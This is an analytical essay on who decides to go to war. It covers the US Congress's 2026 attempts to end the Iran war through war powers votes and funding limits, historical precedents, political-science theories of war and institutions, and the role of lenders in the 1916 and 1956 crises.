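The midterm elections will not remove this obstacle. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India, and take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. They should then be able to pass concurrent resolutions without Republican votes. Overriding a veto in a full Congress would still require at least 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. Democrats would need a twelfth Republican senator if John Fetterman, the one Democrat who has repeatedly voted against ending the war, opposed the override.

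Most Republicans stayed loyal to the president. The three resolutions that passed the House received four, four and seven Republican votes. Party leaders also controlled the timetable, and on 21 May they cancelled a House vote they were about to lose. The day after the Senate's June vote, Trump confronted Republican senators at a lunch that CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* describes as testy. Some senators then changed their votes, and the separate measure that had advanced in May failed.

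Five Republican senators each supported a concurrent resolution at some point, but never all on the same one. Together with every Democrat except Fetterman, they would have made 51 votes, a majority of the full Senate. Fear of losing office cannot fully explain this. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted for the June resolution after losing his party's primary, in which Trump had endorsed an opponent. He still voted against the resolutions in September and November (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, voted yes in September and no in November, saying that he had already made his statement and would work through the funding process instead.

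Public opposition did not change the Senate's position either. A Reuters/Ipsos poll after the midterms found that 71 per cent of respondents wanted Congress to end the war, according to *Duckworth and Van Hollen Threaten a Christmas Shutdown Unless Trump Caves* (2026), a report on Townhall, a conservative site that opposes cutting off funding. Yet the 19 November resolution received one vote fewer than September's.

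If a president ignores the law, a court could in principle order him to obey it, but judges have generally declined to rule on such disputes. In 1999 Tom Campbell, a Republican congressman, and other members sued President Bill Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia, which continued past 60 days. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the members had no right to sue, partly because Congress had other means of stopping the war, such as passing a law or refusing money. But the president could still veto a bill passed by a majority in Congress.

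The Iran case differs in one respect, because both houses voted for withdrawal in June. A House Democratic aide told CNN that the resolution's supporters considered it binding and that whether it was binding would be a legal matter to work out (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, 2026, *House votes to limit Trump’s Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke*). A court deciding that question would have to address *Chadha* and the administration's wider claim that the whole 1973 law is unconstitutional. No court had tested that claim when the House voted in June, according to CBS News' *House votes to rein in Trump on Iran*.

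### Withholding the money

The US government may spend only what Congress has appropriated by law. This gives Congress a stronger position than it has on a war resolution, because a war can continue without agreement on a resolution, but the money runs out if Congress and the president cannot agree on a funding bill. Most funding bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can hold one up.

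Congress was slow to use this power over Vietnam. In January 1971 it repealed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, the 1964 law that had authorised the war, but Nixon continued the war, relying on his powers as commander-in-chief. That month, a ban on paying for American ground troops in Cambodia also became law, about six months after those troops had left. The ban did not cover bombing, which continued.

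Congress took the decisive step in the summer of 1973. American troops had left Vietnam under a peace agreement, but US aircraft were still bombing Cambodia. In June Congress passed a spending bill that would have cut off money for the bombing immediately. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. Supporters of the ban then prepared to attach it to the bills the government needed to keep operating after 30 June, when the financial year ended. Nixon accepted a compromise that barred spending on American combat anywhere in Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing stopped on that date.

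Congress ended American combat in Indochina by refusing to fund it, nine years after authorising the war. Several conditions helped. The troops had already come home, so nobody could argue that a cut-off would leave them without supplies. The Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon. The ban also covered all combat in the countries it named, so he had little room to continue the fighting by calling it something else.

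Democrats are trying a similar approach over Iran. Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*, and the temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December. On 1 December three Democratic senators proposed an amendment to the next temporary bill. It would bar the Defense Department from spending money on the use of force against Iran, including the naval blockade, until Congress authorises the war, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026). The department could still pay for defence against an attack, intelligence work, non-operational support for allies and the evacuation of Americans.

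In return, Democrats would approve money to replace the munitions already used. According to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026), Tammy Duckworth, who leads the effort, was open to $48 billion, the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost, while the administration had asked for about $70 billion. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he would like to think a deal was possible. Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, said he would not support limits on Trump's ability to act in Iran, according to Rainey's *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (2026). White House officials were still taking part in the talks on 5 December.

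The exception for defence could undo much of the ban. The administration has described most of its operations against Iran as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). The proposal's sponsors have tried to narrow the exception by naming the blockade as a use of force and requiring the administration to report defensive operations within three days. It would still be hard to write a rule that lets US forces in the Gulf defend themselves but prevents a president from calling an attack on Iran self-defence. Damian Murphy of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said it was hard to find language "that an administration can't drive a truck through", according to Kelly's *Democrats’ Plan to End Funding for Iran War* (2026).

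A ban would also need Trump's signature. Democrats could refuse to fund the government until he signed, but in a shutdown the armed forces keep operating while many civilian services close. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, opposes the tactic for this reason. Trump said on 1 December that the United States would be "okay" if Congress approved no more money for the war, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. He may be right for some time, since existing funds have already paid for the ships that enforce the blockade. But replacing missiles would require new money, and from January either house could refuse it by a simple majority.

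In ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026), Kaine admits that for Congress to "use the power of the purse to stop a war is unusual."

### The president's case

A president can respond to an attack within hours, while 535 members of Congress need time to learn the facts and agree. This is a good reason to let a president act first, as the War Powers Resolution allows for 60 days, but it is much weaker by the ninth month of a war.

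The need for flexibility lasts longer, because wars rarely keep to a timetable. An enemy who knows about a deadline has a reason to hold out until it passes, and a president might escalate to finish in time. Withdrawing under fire can be dangerous, and 30 extra days may not be enough to do it safely.

Republican leaders have relied most on the related argument that Iran has less reason to make concessions if it expects Congress to stop the war anyway. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said before the June vote that the resolution would weaken the American position in peace talks, and Trump complained that the House had voted during his final negotiations. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, expects the opposite effect, because a president who could no longer fight would have to negotiate.

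Events do not clearly support either side. The two governments agreed their memorandum 15 days after the House vote, so that vote did not prevent a provisional deal. The truce collapsed a few weeks after the Senate vote, but the timing does not show that the vote caused it. By 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement, so the argument that a vote would harm negotiations is weak for now. The same argument could also be made in almost any war, since a president can say that talks are under way or about to begin. A vote could still do damage at a delicate moment, but Congress could reduce that risk by setting a later withdrawal date.

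Presidents also make a constitutional argument. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in 1993 that Congress "could not, by mere legislation, deprive the President" of commander-in-chief powers. If those powers included the decision to continue a war, even a law passed over a veto might not bind the president. But in 1980 the same office had accepted that Congress could impose the 60-day limit.

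### Pressure without a binding vote

Congress can also affect a war by making it politically harder to continue. In 1983 it determined that the War Powers Resolution's time limit had started to run for American marines in Lebanon, and authorised them to stay for 18 months. That October a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and support for the mission in Congress fell. President Ronald Reagan withdrew the marines in February 1984, more than a year before the authorisation was due to expire. Growing opposition in Congress probably contributed, but the casualties and the Lebanese government's collapsing position also gave him reasons to withdraw.

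The record on Iran is less encouraging for Congress. Within weeks of the Senate's vote on the Iran war powers resolution, US forces were bombing Iran every night. *House Passes Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for an anti-war site, had suggested that passing the measure in both houses could make it politically harder to restart full-scale bombing.

The elections may have had more effect. The two countries exchanged limited strikes in October and November, but by early December Trump had not returned to a large bombing campaign. Dmitry Suslov, a Russian foreign-policy scholar quoted by Эксперт, thinks the midterm result made it difficult for him to do so. Trump's explanation is that the blockade is working. If the elections did restrain him, the votes in Congress may have helped indirectly. Democrats kept forcing votes partly to make Republicans take a public position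 on the war, and voters then named the war among their main concerns.

Leaders may also choose a smaller war, or none, because they expect the legislature to oppose them. These choices seldom lead to a vote, so a list of failed resolutions probably understates Congress's influence. But this pressure works only on a president who cares about the political consequences. When asked in May about making a deal with Iran before the midterms, Trump said he was "in no hurry".

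## Are wars likelier when fewer people decide?

Sharing the power to go to war slows a state's decisions, a delay usually justified by the claim that it leads to fewer or better-chosen wars. Most of the evidence comes from comparing democracies with dictatorships, which differ in much more than the number of people who decide. Democracies also tend to be richer, trade more and belong to the same alliances. Such comparisons can therefore show that shared control and peace are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

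### Those who bear the costs

Immanuel Kant made the classic argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that citizens will hesitate to start a war if the government needs their consent, because they must fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property, Kant argued, gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties, so he can go to war for a trivial reason. Kant favored republics, by which he meant representative governments that separate making laws from carrying them out. He distrusted direct democracy because the same majority does both.

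Kant's argument is about who pays more than about how many decide. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), turned that idea into a model. Country j is considering an attack on country i. Their wealth is wⱼ and wᵢ, and j would win with probability pⱼᵢ. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The leader of j controls a share aⱼ of the country's wealth and would receive a share a′ⱼ of the spoils. Political bias is the ratio of these shares:

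Bⱼ = a′ⱼ / aⱼ

The leader expects to gain pⱼᵢ × G × a′ⱼ × wᵢ from a war and to lose [C + (1 − pⱼᵢ) × G] × aⱼ × wⱼ. Dividing both by aⱼ gives the condition under which the leader wants to fight:

Bⱼ × pⱼᵢ × G × wᵢ > [C + (1 − pⱼᵢ) × G] × wⱼ

If the bias is 1, the leader weighs gains against losses just as the whole country would. Suppose each country has wealth of 200 and an even chance of winning, the winner takes half of the loser's wealth, and fighting costs each side 5 per cent of its wealth. Each country then expects to gain 0.5 × 0.5 × 200 = 50 and lose (0.05 + 0.25) × 200 = 60, so it expects to be 10 worse off by fighting. If its leader collects 20 per cent of the gains but bears only 10 per cent of the losses, a bias of 2, the leader expects to gain 10 and lose 6, and so prefers war. Any bias above 60/50 = 1.2 would be enough.

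The other country might still buy peace. It also expects to lose 10 from a war, so an unbiased leader there would pay up to 10 to avoid one. Jackson and Morelli assume that the biased leader keeps the same enlarged share of a payment as they would of the spoils. In this example, that leader would accept no less than 50 − 60/Bⱼ.

| Bias of the leader of j | Smallest payment the leader would accept | Result |
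|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Peace, because neither side wants war |
| 1.4 | About 7 | Peace, because the other country pays |
| 1.5 | 10 | Peace, but only just |
| 2 | 20 | War, because the other country would pay no more than 10 |

A deal can be easier to reach when war would be more destructive. If fighting cost each side 10 per cent of its wealth instead of 5, the threatened country would pay up to 20, and the leader with a bias of 2 would settle for 15. All this assumes that a leader who takes the money then keeps the peace. Without a way to enforce the bargain, even two unbiased countries can go to war.

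In the model, two unbiased countries never fight if they can make enforceable bargains. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and offer it as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other. This explanation holds only if democratic leaders are less biased on average, which the model assumes. A sole ruler who stood to lose as much as everyone else would be as cautious as an electorate, and a majority of voters could be reckless if they expected a minority to do the fighting. Bias can also be below 1, for example when a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

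Letting more people choose the leader doesn't guarantee an unbiased one, because voters may want a biased leader. In the example, a leader with a bias of 1.5 extracts a payment of 10 from the neighbouring country, while a faithful representative of the citizens gets nothing. A bias of 2 leads to war instead. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries choose leaders without knowing how much a future war might yield, they may accept some risk of war in return for better bargains.

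Biased leaders also accept worse odds. With the original numbers, an unbiased leader finds war worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 55 per cent, while a leader with a bias of 2 needs only about 37 per cent. Jackson and Morelli suggest this is one reason democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies.

### The supporters a leader has to keep

Selectorate theory also starts from the leader's incentives, but looks at the supporters the leader depends on. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator might need a few dozen generals and officials, and can reward each one with money or posts. An elected leader needs millions of voters, too many to reward individually, and so has to offer policies that benefit everyone, such as security.

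The number of people who decide on war affects what a leader can gain by fighting. If 20 generals split the income from a captured oilfield, each gets 5% of it, but if ten million voters split it, each share is too small to notice. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) that territory works similarly. A king who wants revenue gains new taxpayers by conquest. Citizens of a democracy would not get lower taxes or better services from conquest unless a larger government were much more efficient, and in that case both peoples would do better to unite peacefully. Fearon adds that two such kings must arm against each other, and the expense makes them more willing to risk war in a crisis.

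The size of the coalition also affects how hard a leader tries to win. Suppose a leader at war has 100 in reserve. Spending it on the army would raise the chance of victory from 50 to 80 per cent, and victory is worth 5 to each supporter, so the spending is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to each. With 20 supporters, each would give up 5 in private rewards, so they would rather have the money. With 200, each would give up only 0.5, so they would want it spent on the army.

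Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, conclude from this kind of reasoning that leaders with large coalitions put more resources into a war once they are in it, which makes them unattractive targets. They also conclude that these leaders start only wars they expect to win, because defeat is more likely to cost them their jobs. Two democracies in a dispute therefore have good reason to negotiate, since each would face an opponent that fights hard. A democracy has less reason to hold back against a much weaker state.

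A game experiment summarised in Peace Science Digest offers some support. Players acting as democratic leaders chose diplomacy 99 per cent of the time against another democracy and 98 per cent against an autocracy. Players acting as autocrats chose it 74 per cent of the time against a democracy, but only half the time against another autocracy. Democracies won almost two-thirds of the time, although both kinds of state had the same resources. Wealth, trade and old alliances cannot explain that difference. But the experimenters set the rewards, so the game shows how people respond to them, not whether real leaders face them.

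A winning coalition is also different from the group that decides whether to go to war. An American president answers to tens of millions of voters but can order an attack alone, while a ruling party's committee may vote on a war and answer to almost nobody outside it. Selectorate theory explains who can punish a leader after the decision, and is much less useful for judging whether a veto beforehand, like the Bundestag's, makes war rarer.

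### When voters make it harder to back down

Accountability can also push a leader towards war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down in public suffers political damage at home, which Fearon calls audience costs, and the damage grows as the confrontation goes on.

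Suppose war would leave a leader 10 points worse off than conceding, so at first she would rather concede. If each week of public threats adds 3 points to the political damage she would suffer by conceding, then after four weeks the added damage is 12 points and she would rather fight. A leader who was only bluffing would have backed down earlier, so her opponent can infer from her staying in that she is less likely to be bluffing. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He expected democracies to have this advantage because voters can punish a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can.

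Audience costs could prevent wars that begin because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. They could also trap two leaders in a war when both would have preferred a quiet compromise at the start. So their overall effect on the number of wars is unclear even in theory.

If voters mainly restrain their leader, a foreign government has reason to doubt a democracy's threats and resist them, but if voters punish bluffing, it has reason to take the threats seriously. Supporters of both ideas cite the peace among democracies, so that peace cannot be used to decide between them.

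Scholars still disagree about whether leaders face audience costs at all and how to test for them (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*). One difficulty is that leaders who fear punishment avoid making empty threats, so there are few to study. Case studies of past crises have found little punishment for inconsistency alone. Voters who oppose a war do not seem to mind when a leader threatens one and then drops the threat. In 2013, for example, Obama backed away from strikes on Syria that most Americans opposed, although he had called the use of chemical weapons a red line. Dictators threatened by democracies also do not seem to reason about those threats as the theory requires. Leaders can also lose support for making a threat in the first place, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

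### Peace among democracies

Political scientists use "democratic peace" for two claims. The better supported one is that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are. The broader claim, that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone, is harder to defend. Britain and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Such wars are possible in Jackson and Morelli's model, because a single biased leader can be enough for a war.

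Even the pattern behind the narrower claim might be partly due to chance. Wars are rare, and until the twentieth century so were democracies. Suppose any two states have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war with each other in a given year. Ten pairs of democracies would then have about a 61 per cent chance of going 50 years without a war within any pair, even if democracy made no difference. For a hundred pairs, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Real wars spread from one pair of states to another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the large number of democracies since 1945 matters so much to the evidence.

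The same period is the hardest to interpret, because most of those democracies were on the same side in the Cold War. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa, in *Polities and Peace* (1995), found that pairs of democracies were significantly less likely to fight each other, but only after 1945. They suggested that a common interest in resisting the Soviet Union explained the peace better than democracy did. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, however, in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), studied pairs of states between 1950 and 1985 and found that democracy and trade were each associated with fewer military disputes, even after allowing for alliances.

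Statistical adjustment can't fully settle whether democracy itself causes the peace among democracies. Democracies may form alliances partly because they are democracies, so adjusting for alliances may also remove part of democracy's effect. Peace may also help cause democracy, since a country with peaceful borders has less need of a powerful executive and may find it easier to become or stay democratic. Although the pattern of peace among democracies is strong, it gives little basis for predicting what would happen if one country gave its parliament a veto over going to war.

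### One dictator or several

Comparing dictatorships with each other avoids some of these problems, because none of them holds competitive elections. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted dictatorships by whether other members of the regime could hold the leader to account, and whether those people were mainly civilians or soldiers. For the years 1946 to 1999, she then compared how often each type started a militarised dispute, which is a threat, display or use of force against another state.

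| | Insiders can restrain or remove the leader | Nobody reliably can |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | "Machine", such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | "Boss", such as the Soviet Union under Stalin |
| Military | "Junta", such as Argentina from 1976 to 1983 | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

The civilian machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, although their citizens had no real vote. The other three types of regime started more disputes. This suggests that a few dozen party officials who can dismiss a leader may restrain that leader about as well as an electorate does.

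Giving more people a veto makes war less likely only if they would sometimes use it. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though several officers in its junta had to agree first. Weeks argues that officers are less sceptical of force than civilians are, so a leader who depends on them faces little resistance to a war.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern with a different classification. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) summarises earlier results that single-party regimes tended to be somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships, and that personalist regimes, where one person holds power, tended to be more prone to conflict.

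These are still correlations. Weeks notes that the people who become personalist dictators tend to have traits that incline them towards force. A leader who took power violently and then removed his rivals may be aggressive because nobody restrains him, but his aggression may also be the reason nobody is left to do so. Both are probably true, so adding a council would not make such a regime peaceful, and he would probably purge the council anyway.

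Leaders' backgrounds seem to affect how likely they are to start wars. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state in office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start disputes and wars. One plausible reason is that people become familiar with force through military service but learn how much harm it does only in combat. But countries don't choose leaders at random, and a state that expects a war may prefer a former soldier.

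If the leader's character affects the decision to go to war, a state's behaviour is more variable, as well as more dangerous on average, when few people control that decision. A cautious sole ruler may stay out of a war that a cabinet would have joined, and a reckless one may start a war that no cabinet would have approved.

### What changes when a leader is killed

Researchers cannot assign leaders to countries, but chance sometimes decides whether a leader survives an assassination attempt. In November 1939, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. *Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where an assassin tried and failed, to separate the effect of losing a leader from the conditions that lead people to attack one.

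The study used newspaper archives to identify 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Its main tests used the 251 cases in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Comparing successful and failed attempts is fair if luck decided the outcome, so the study checked whether the two groups differed beforehand. Regime type, recent wars, and the leader's age and time in office were all similar. Of the eight characteristics checked, only population differed significantly.

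They then compared each country's involvement in war a year after the attempt with its involvement a year before:

- Killing the leader made no measurable difference to whether a new war began.
- In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, killing the leader lowered the probability that the war continued by 25 percentage points. The evidence is weak. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100, or 13 by another test, and the effect was not significant in the period after 1945.
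- In smaller conflicts after 1945, a successful assassination raised the probability that the fighting intensified by 33 percentage points, with similar uncertainty.

Leaders may still matter to the start of wars, despite the first result. New wars are rare, and with 59 deaths in 130 years the method could easily miss a real effect. Jones and Olken also counted civil wars together with wars between states, and an assassination can have quite different consequences in a civil war. They say that, taken literally, the result suggests the First World War might have begun even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. That reads too much into it, and they point out that he was an heir and not a ruler, so his death isn't in their data.

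The results for political institutions are clearer. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, while the killing of a democratic leader had no measurable effect. Leaders therefore seem to matter more where institutions restrain them less. This supports part of the case against narrow control, but the study does not test the rest, because an assassination changes who rules and only sometimes changes how many people share the decision.

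### Bargaining among the few in a democracy

In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that voters restrain leaders less than the theories about voters assume. In her account, most voters know little about foreign policy and take their cues from people they trust, so a leader considering war worries first about a small set of elites: senior legislators, military commanders and cabinet members. These elites can make a decision more politically damaging by criticising it in public or leaking against it. Leaders seek their support by offering them influence over policy or help with other priorities, and by controlling what they know.

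Bargains of this kind can lead to war as well as prevent it. Saunders argues that Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam partly to keep the backing of hawkish insiders whose opposition could have damaged his domestic programme. She also thinks leaders from the more dovish party have more reason to make such concessions, because they fear looking weak.

If Saunders is right, democracies and the dictatorships that Weeks calls machines are more alike than their constitutions suggest, since in both a few dozen insiders provide most of the restraint on leaders. Blair's reliance on a handful of colleagues over Iraq fits this picture fairly well. But elections affect what the insiders want. A legislator who expects voters to punish a failed war has a reason for caution that a party official in a dictatorship may lack. Saunders's evidence comes mainly from detailed histories of American wars, which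 show how bargains happened but not how often they changed a decision.

### Ending a war

A sole ruler can sometimes stop a war faster than a democracy can. After China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, Deng Xiaoping did not need a legislature to agree that the campaign had achieved enough. China announced its withdrawal after less than three weeks and had its troops out by mid-March.

The advantage depends on the ruler wanting to stop. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), George Downs and David Rocke showed why a leader may want to keep fighting. Suppose a leader will lose power if the war ends in defeat today, and has a 10 per cent chance of turning it around by fighting for another year. The extra year would kill thousands of the country's people, but the leader would lose nothing more than defeat today would take. The threat of removal can come from voters as well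 as generals, so accountability may make a leader slower to start a war and also slower to give up a losing one. A dictator who expects prison or death after a defeat has even more reason to continue.

A state can share the decision to start a war without giving the same people a veto over ending it. It could require broad consent to start a war and, as the War Powers Resolution does after 60 days, fresh consent to continue it. A leader could then still end a war early alone, as Deng could, but would have to persuade other people before gambling on another year of fighting.

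## Do lenders, taxpayers and arms makers decide on war?

A leader who wants to fight needs money as well as consent. Taxes seldom bring in enough at the start of a war, so governments borrow, create money, turn to allies or use up weapons already paid for. The people who supply the money or weapons might stop a war by refusing, or might push a government into one for profit. Lenders have helped to stop a war at least once. There is much weaker evidence that arms makers start wars, although they do influence how much governments spend on preparing for war.

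### Fighting first and taxing later

Suppose a war will cost £100 million. A government could collect the whole sum in one year's taxes. If it sells 20-year bonds at 5 per cent interest instead, it needs about £8 million a year, and most of the payments fall due after the fighting has ended. At 10 per cent, the same £8 million a year would support a loan of only about £68 million, so a government with cheap credit can field a bigger army on the same taxes.

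Kant thought this ease of borrowing was the problem. An article in *Perpetual Peace* would forbid states to borrow for their quarrels abroad, though they could still borrow for roads, new settlements or stores of grain. War debts can keep growing, he wrote, because the creditors never all demand repayment at once. A ruler can therefore draw on a larger war fund than the treasuries of all other states put together, until tax revenue eventually falls short. Kant added that the borrower's bankruptcy would hurt innocent states too, which gave them the right to ally against the borrower. His objection follows from his argument about consent, since citizens who don't yet have to pay for a war have less reason to refuse it.

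*The Democratic Advantage* (2003), by the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast, describes the same ease of borrowing as a strength. Lenders will lend more, and at lower interest, if they can punish a government for defaulting, for example through a parliament in which bondholders have seats. Britain is the standard example. Parliament took control of the public finances after 1688, and the rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739. The French crown could default more or less at will, and partly defaulted in 1770. Credit helps to explain what the historian Suri, in *State Finance and National Power*, describes as Britain's repeated victories over richer empires.

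So the parliament that could restrain a king's wars also made them easier to pay for. But this borrowing advantage may not extend to every democracy. Kalyanpur's *The Price of Power* summarises research by Sebastian Saiegh, which found that democracies in the developing world are more likely than autocracies there to reschedule their debts, and do not systematically pay lower interest. Many of those governments borrow from foreigners, who have no seats in their parliaments.

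Lenders can refuse a government new loans, but they cannot demand early repayment of bonds they already hold. They can sell those bonds, which makes further borrowing more expensive. Refusing to lend stops a war only if the government also cannot raise taxes, find another lender or have its central bank create the money. A central bank cannot create foreign currency, so a state that must pay foreigners for oil, food or artillery shells is the most vulnerable to losing access to loans.

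### Bankers who dread war

In *Appeasing Bankers* (2008), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argues that financiers usually want peace out of self-interest. Their business depends on stable prices, sound public finances and open markets, and a major war threatens all of these. He also argues that states which give way to an adversary when they ought to resist are often appeasing their own bankers.

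In Kirshner's cases, bankers also often lose. American financiers opposed war with Spain in 1898, but Congress declared it anyway. In Japan, assassins killed Junnosuke Inoue in 1932, shortly after he left office as finance minister, and rebel soldiers killed Korekiyo Takahashi in 1936 while he held the same post. Both had tried to hold down military spending. In interwar France, by contrast, he argues that financial orthodoxy did hold back the response to Germany. Bankers had influence in all three countries, but nothing close to a veto in Japan or the United States.

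Kirshner's finding is about the financial community as a whole. A bank with a contract to supply one side in a war has different interests from a bank that mostly lends to merchants, and the most famous case of war finance involves a bank with such a supply contract.

### J.P. Morgan and the Allies, 1914–17

In August 1914 the US government discouraged American banks from lending to any country at war. The secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, called money the worst of contraband because it commands everything else. But Britain and France were buying American grain, cotton and munitions, and by 1915 they were running short of dollars. The administration first allowed short-term credits and then full loans, because without them the Allies would have had to cut their orders.

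J.P. Morgan & Co. gained from both buying goods for Britain and France and arranging their loans. It became Britain's purchasing agent in January 1915 and France's a few months later, bought goods worth about $3 billion and earned roughly $30 million in commission. In October 1915 it organised a five-year loan of $500 million to the two governments at 5 per cent. Many American investors were reluctant to buy the bonds, which had no security beyond the borrowers' promise to pay. Britain put up shares and bonds as collateral for its next three loans, of $250 million, $300 million and $250 million.

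By October 1916 the British Treasury had to find £5 million a day for the war, about £2 million of it in North America. Kathleen Burk's history *Britain, America and the Sinews of War* (1985) describes the growing alarm in London. Reginald McKenna, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned the cabinet that by June 1917 the US president would be able to "dictate his own terms to us".

A month later, President Woodrow Wilson tried to use American credit to push both sides to negotiate. Morgan's was planning to sell short-term British and French government bills without collateral, possibly up to $1 billion of them. The Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the US banking system, was about to publish a warning about such bills, and Wilson strengthened it. The Board published the warning on 28 November, advising banks and investors against the bills. Morgan's abandoned the sale, Britain lost gold,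 and the bank had to let Britain run up an overdraft of several hundred million dollars.

Nobody knows whether a longer refusal would have forced Britain to negotiate. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine attacks on 1 February 1917, the Board softened its warning in March, and Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April. The US Treasury then began lending to the Allies directly, so they no longer depended much on private lenders. Britain would probably have had to cut its American purchases severely without the Treasury's loans, but that would not necessarily have led it to make peace.

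Critics later charged that the bankers had drawn the United States into the war to protect their money. Before the country entered the war, American investors had lent the Allies about $2.3 billion and Germany about $27 million, so they had more to lose from an Allied defeat. But much of the British debt was backed by collateral, and Wilson had damaged the bankers' business only four months before he asked for war. The loans probably had a less direct effect. American exporters and workers had come to depend on Allied orders, which made it politically hard for any president to cut off the trade that German submarines were attacking.

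### Suez, 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt, and Israel invaded on 29 October. British and French troops landed on 5 November. They had not told President Eisenhower, who opposed the operation.

Britain's weak point was the pound. The government had promised to hold it at $2.80, and did so by buying pounds with its reserves of gold and dollars whenever others sold them. Here are the main figures:

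- The reserves stood at $2,244 million at the end of October and fell by $279 million in November, or about an eighth in one month.
- That left $1,965 million, below the $2 billion that many in the markets treated as a safe minimum.
- Britain wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States had the largest vote, and American officials would not support a loan before Britain complied with UN demands.

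The chancellor, Harold Macmillan, had been one of the strongest supporters of the invasion. On 6 November he reportedly told colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in a week, when the real loss was nearer £30 million. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire that day. American officials still withheld financial help until Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion for Britain, of which $561 million was available at once, and the US Export-Import Bank added a credit line of $500 million.

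Britain faced other pressures besides finance. The UN had called for a ceasefire, the Soviet Union had made threats, and the Labour opposition was against the war. Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships, and the United States was holding back emergency oil. Egypt and Israel had also stopped fighting, which removed the official reason for the landing. France was under less financial pressure, and James Boughton, the IMF's historian, points out in *Northwest of Suez* (2001) that it had arranged its own IMF credit in October. France stopped because Britain did. Still, the threat to the pound seems to have been decisive for Macmillan, and it gave the United States control over how long British troops could stay.

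It did not give the United States control over whether they went. Eisenhower could refuse help only once Britain needed it, and by then the troops had landed. Britain could also have let the pound fall and kept fighting, though this would have harmed trade and alarmed the many countries that kept their savings in sterling. The refusal worked because ministers cared more about the pound than about the canal.

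| Borrower | What it needed from outside | Who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, 1916–17 | Dollars for American supplies | American investors, under pressure from their government | Lending fell, then the United States joined the war and lent the money itself |
| Britain, 1956 | Dollars to support the pound | The United States, directly and through the IMF | Ceasefire and withdrawal |
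| United States, 2026 | Nothing it could not pay for in its own currency | No single lender | The war continued |

In both British cases, the effective refusal came from a government. In 1916 private investors followed the Federal Reserve Board's warning, and in 1956 currency traders sold pounds to protect their own money. A government can use credit to pressure another country because it can give up the profit on a loan for the sake of policy, whereas a bank that refuses to lend usually loses the business to another bank.

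Ukraine has needed outside money to fight Russia on the present scale, and European leaders agreed in December 2025 to lend it €90 billion over two years. If lenders withdrew such support, they could weaken Ukraine's defence but could not end the war, because Russia would still be attacking.

### What people will support when they have to pay

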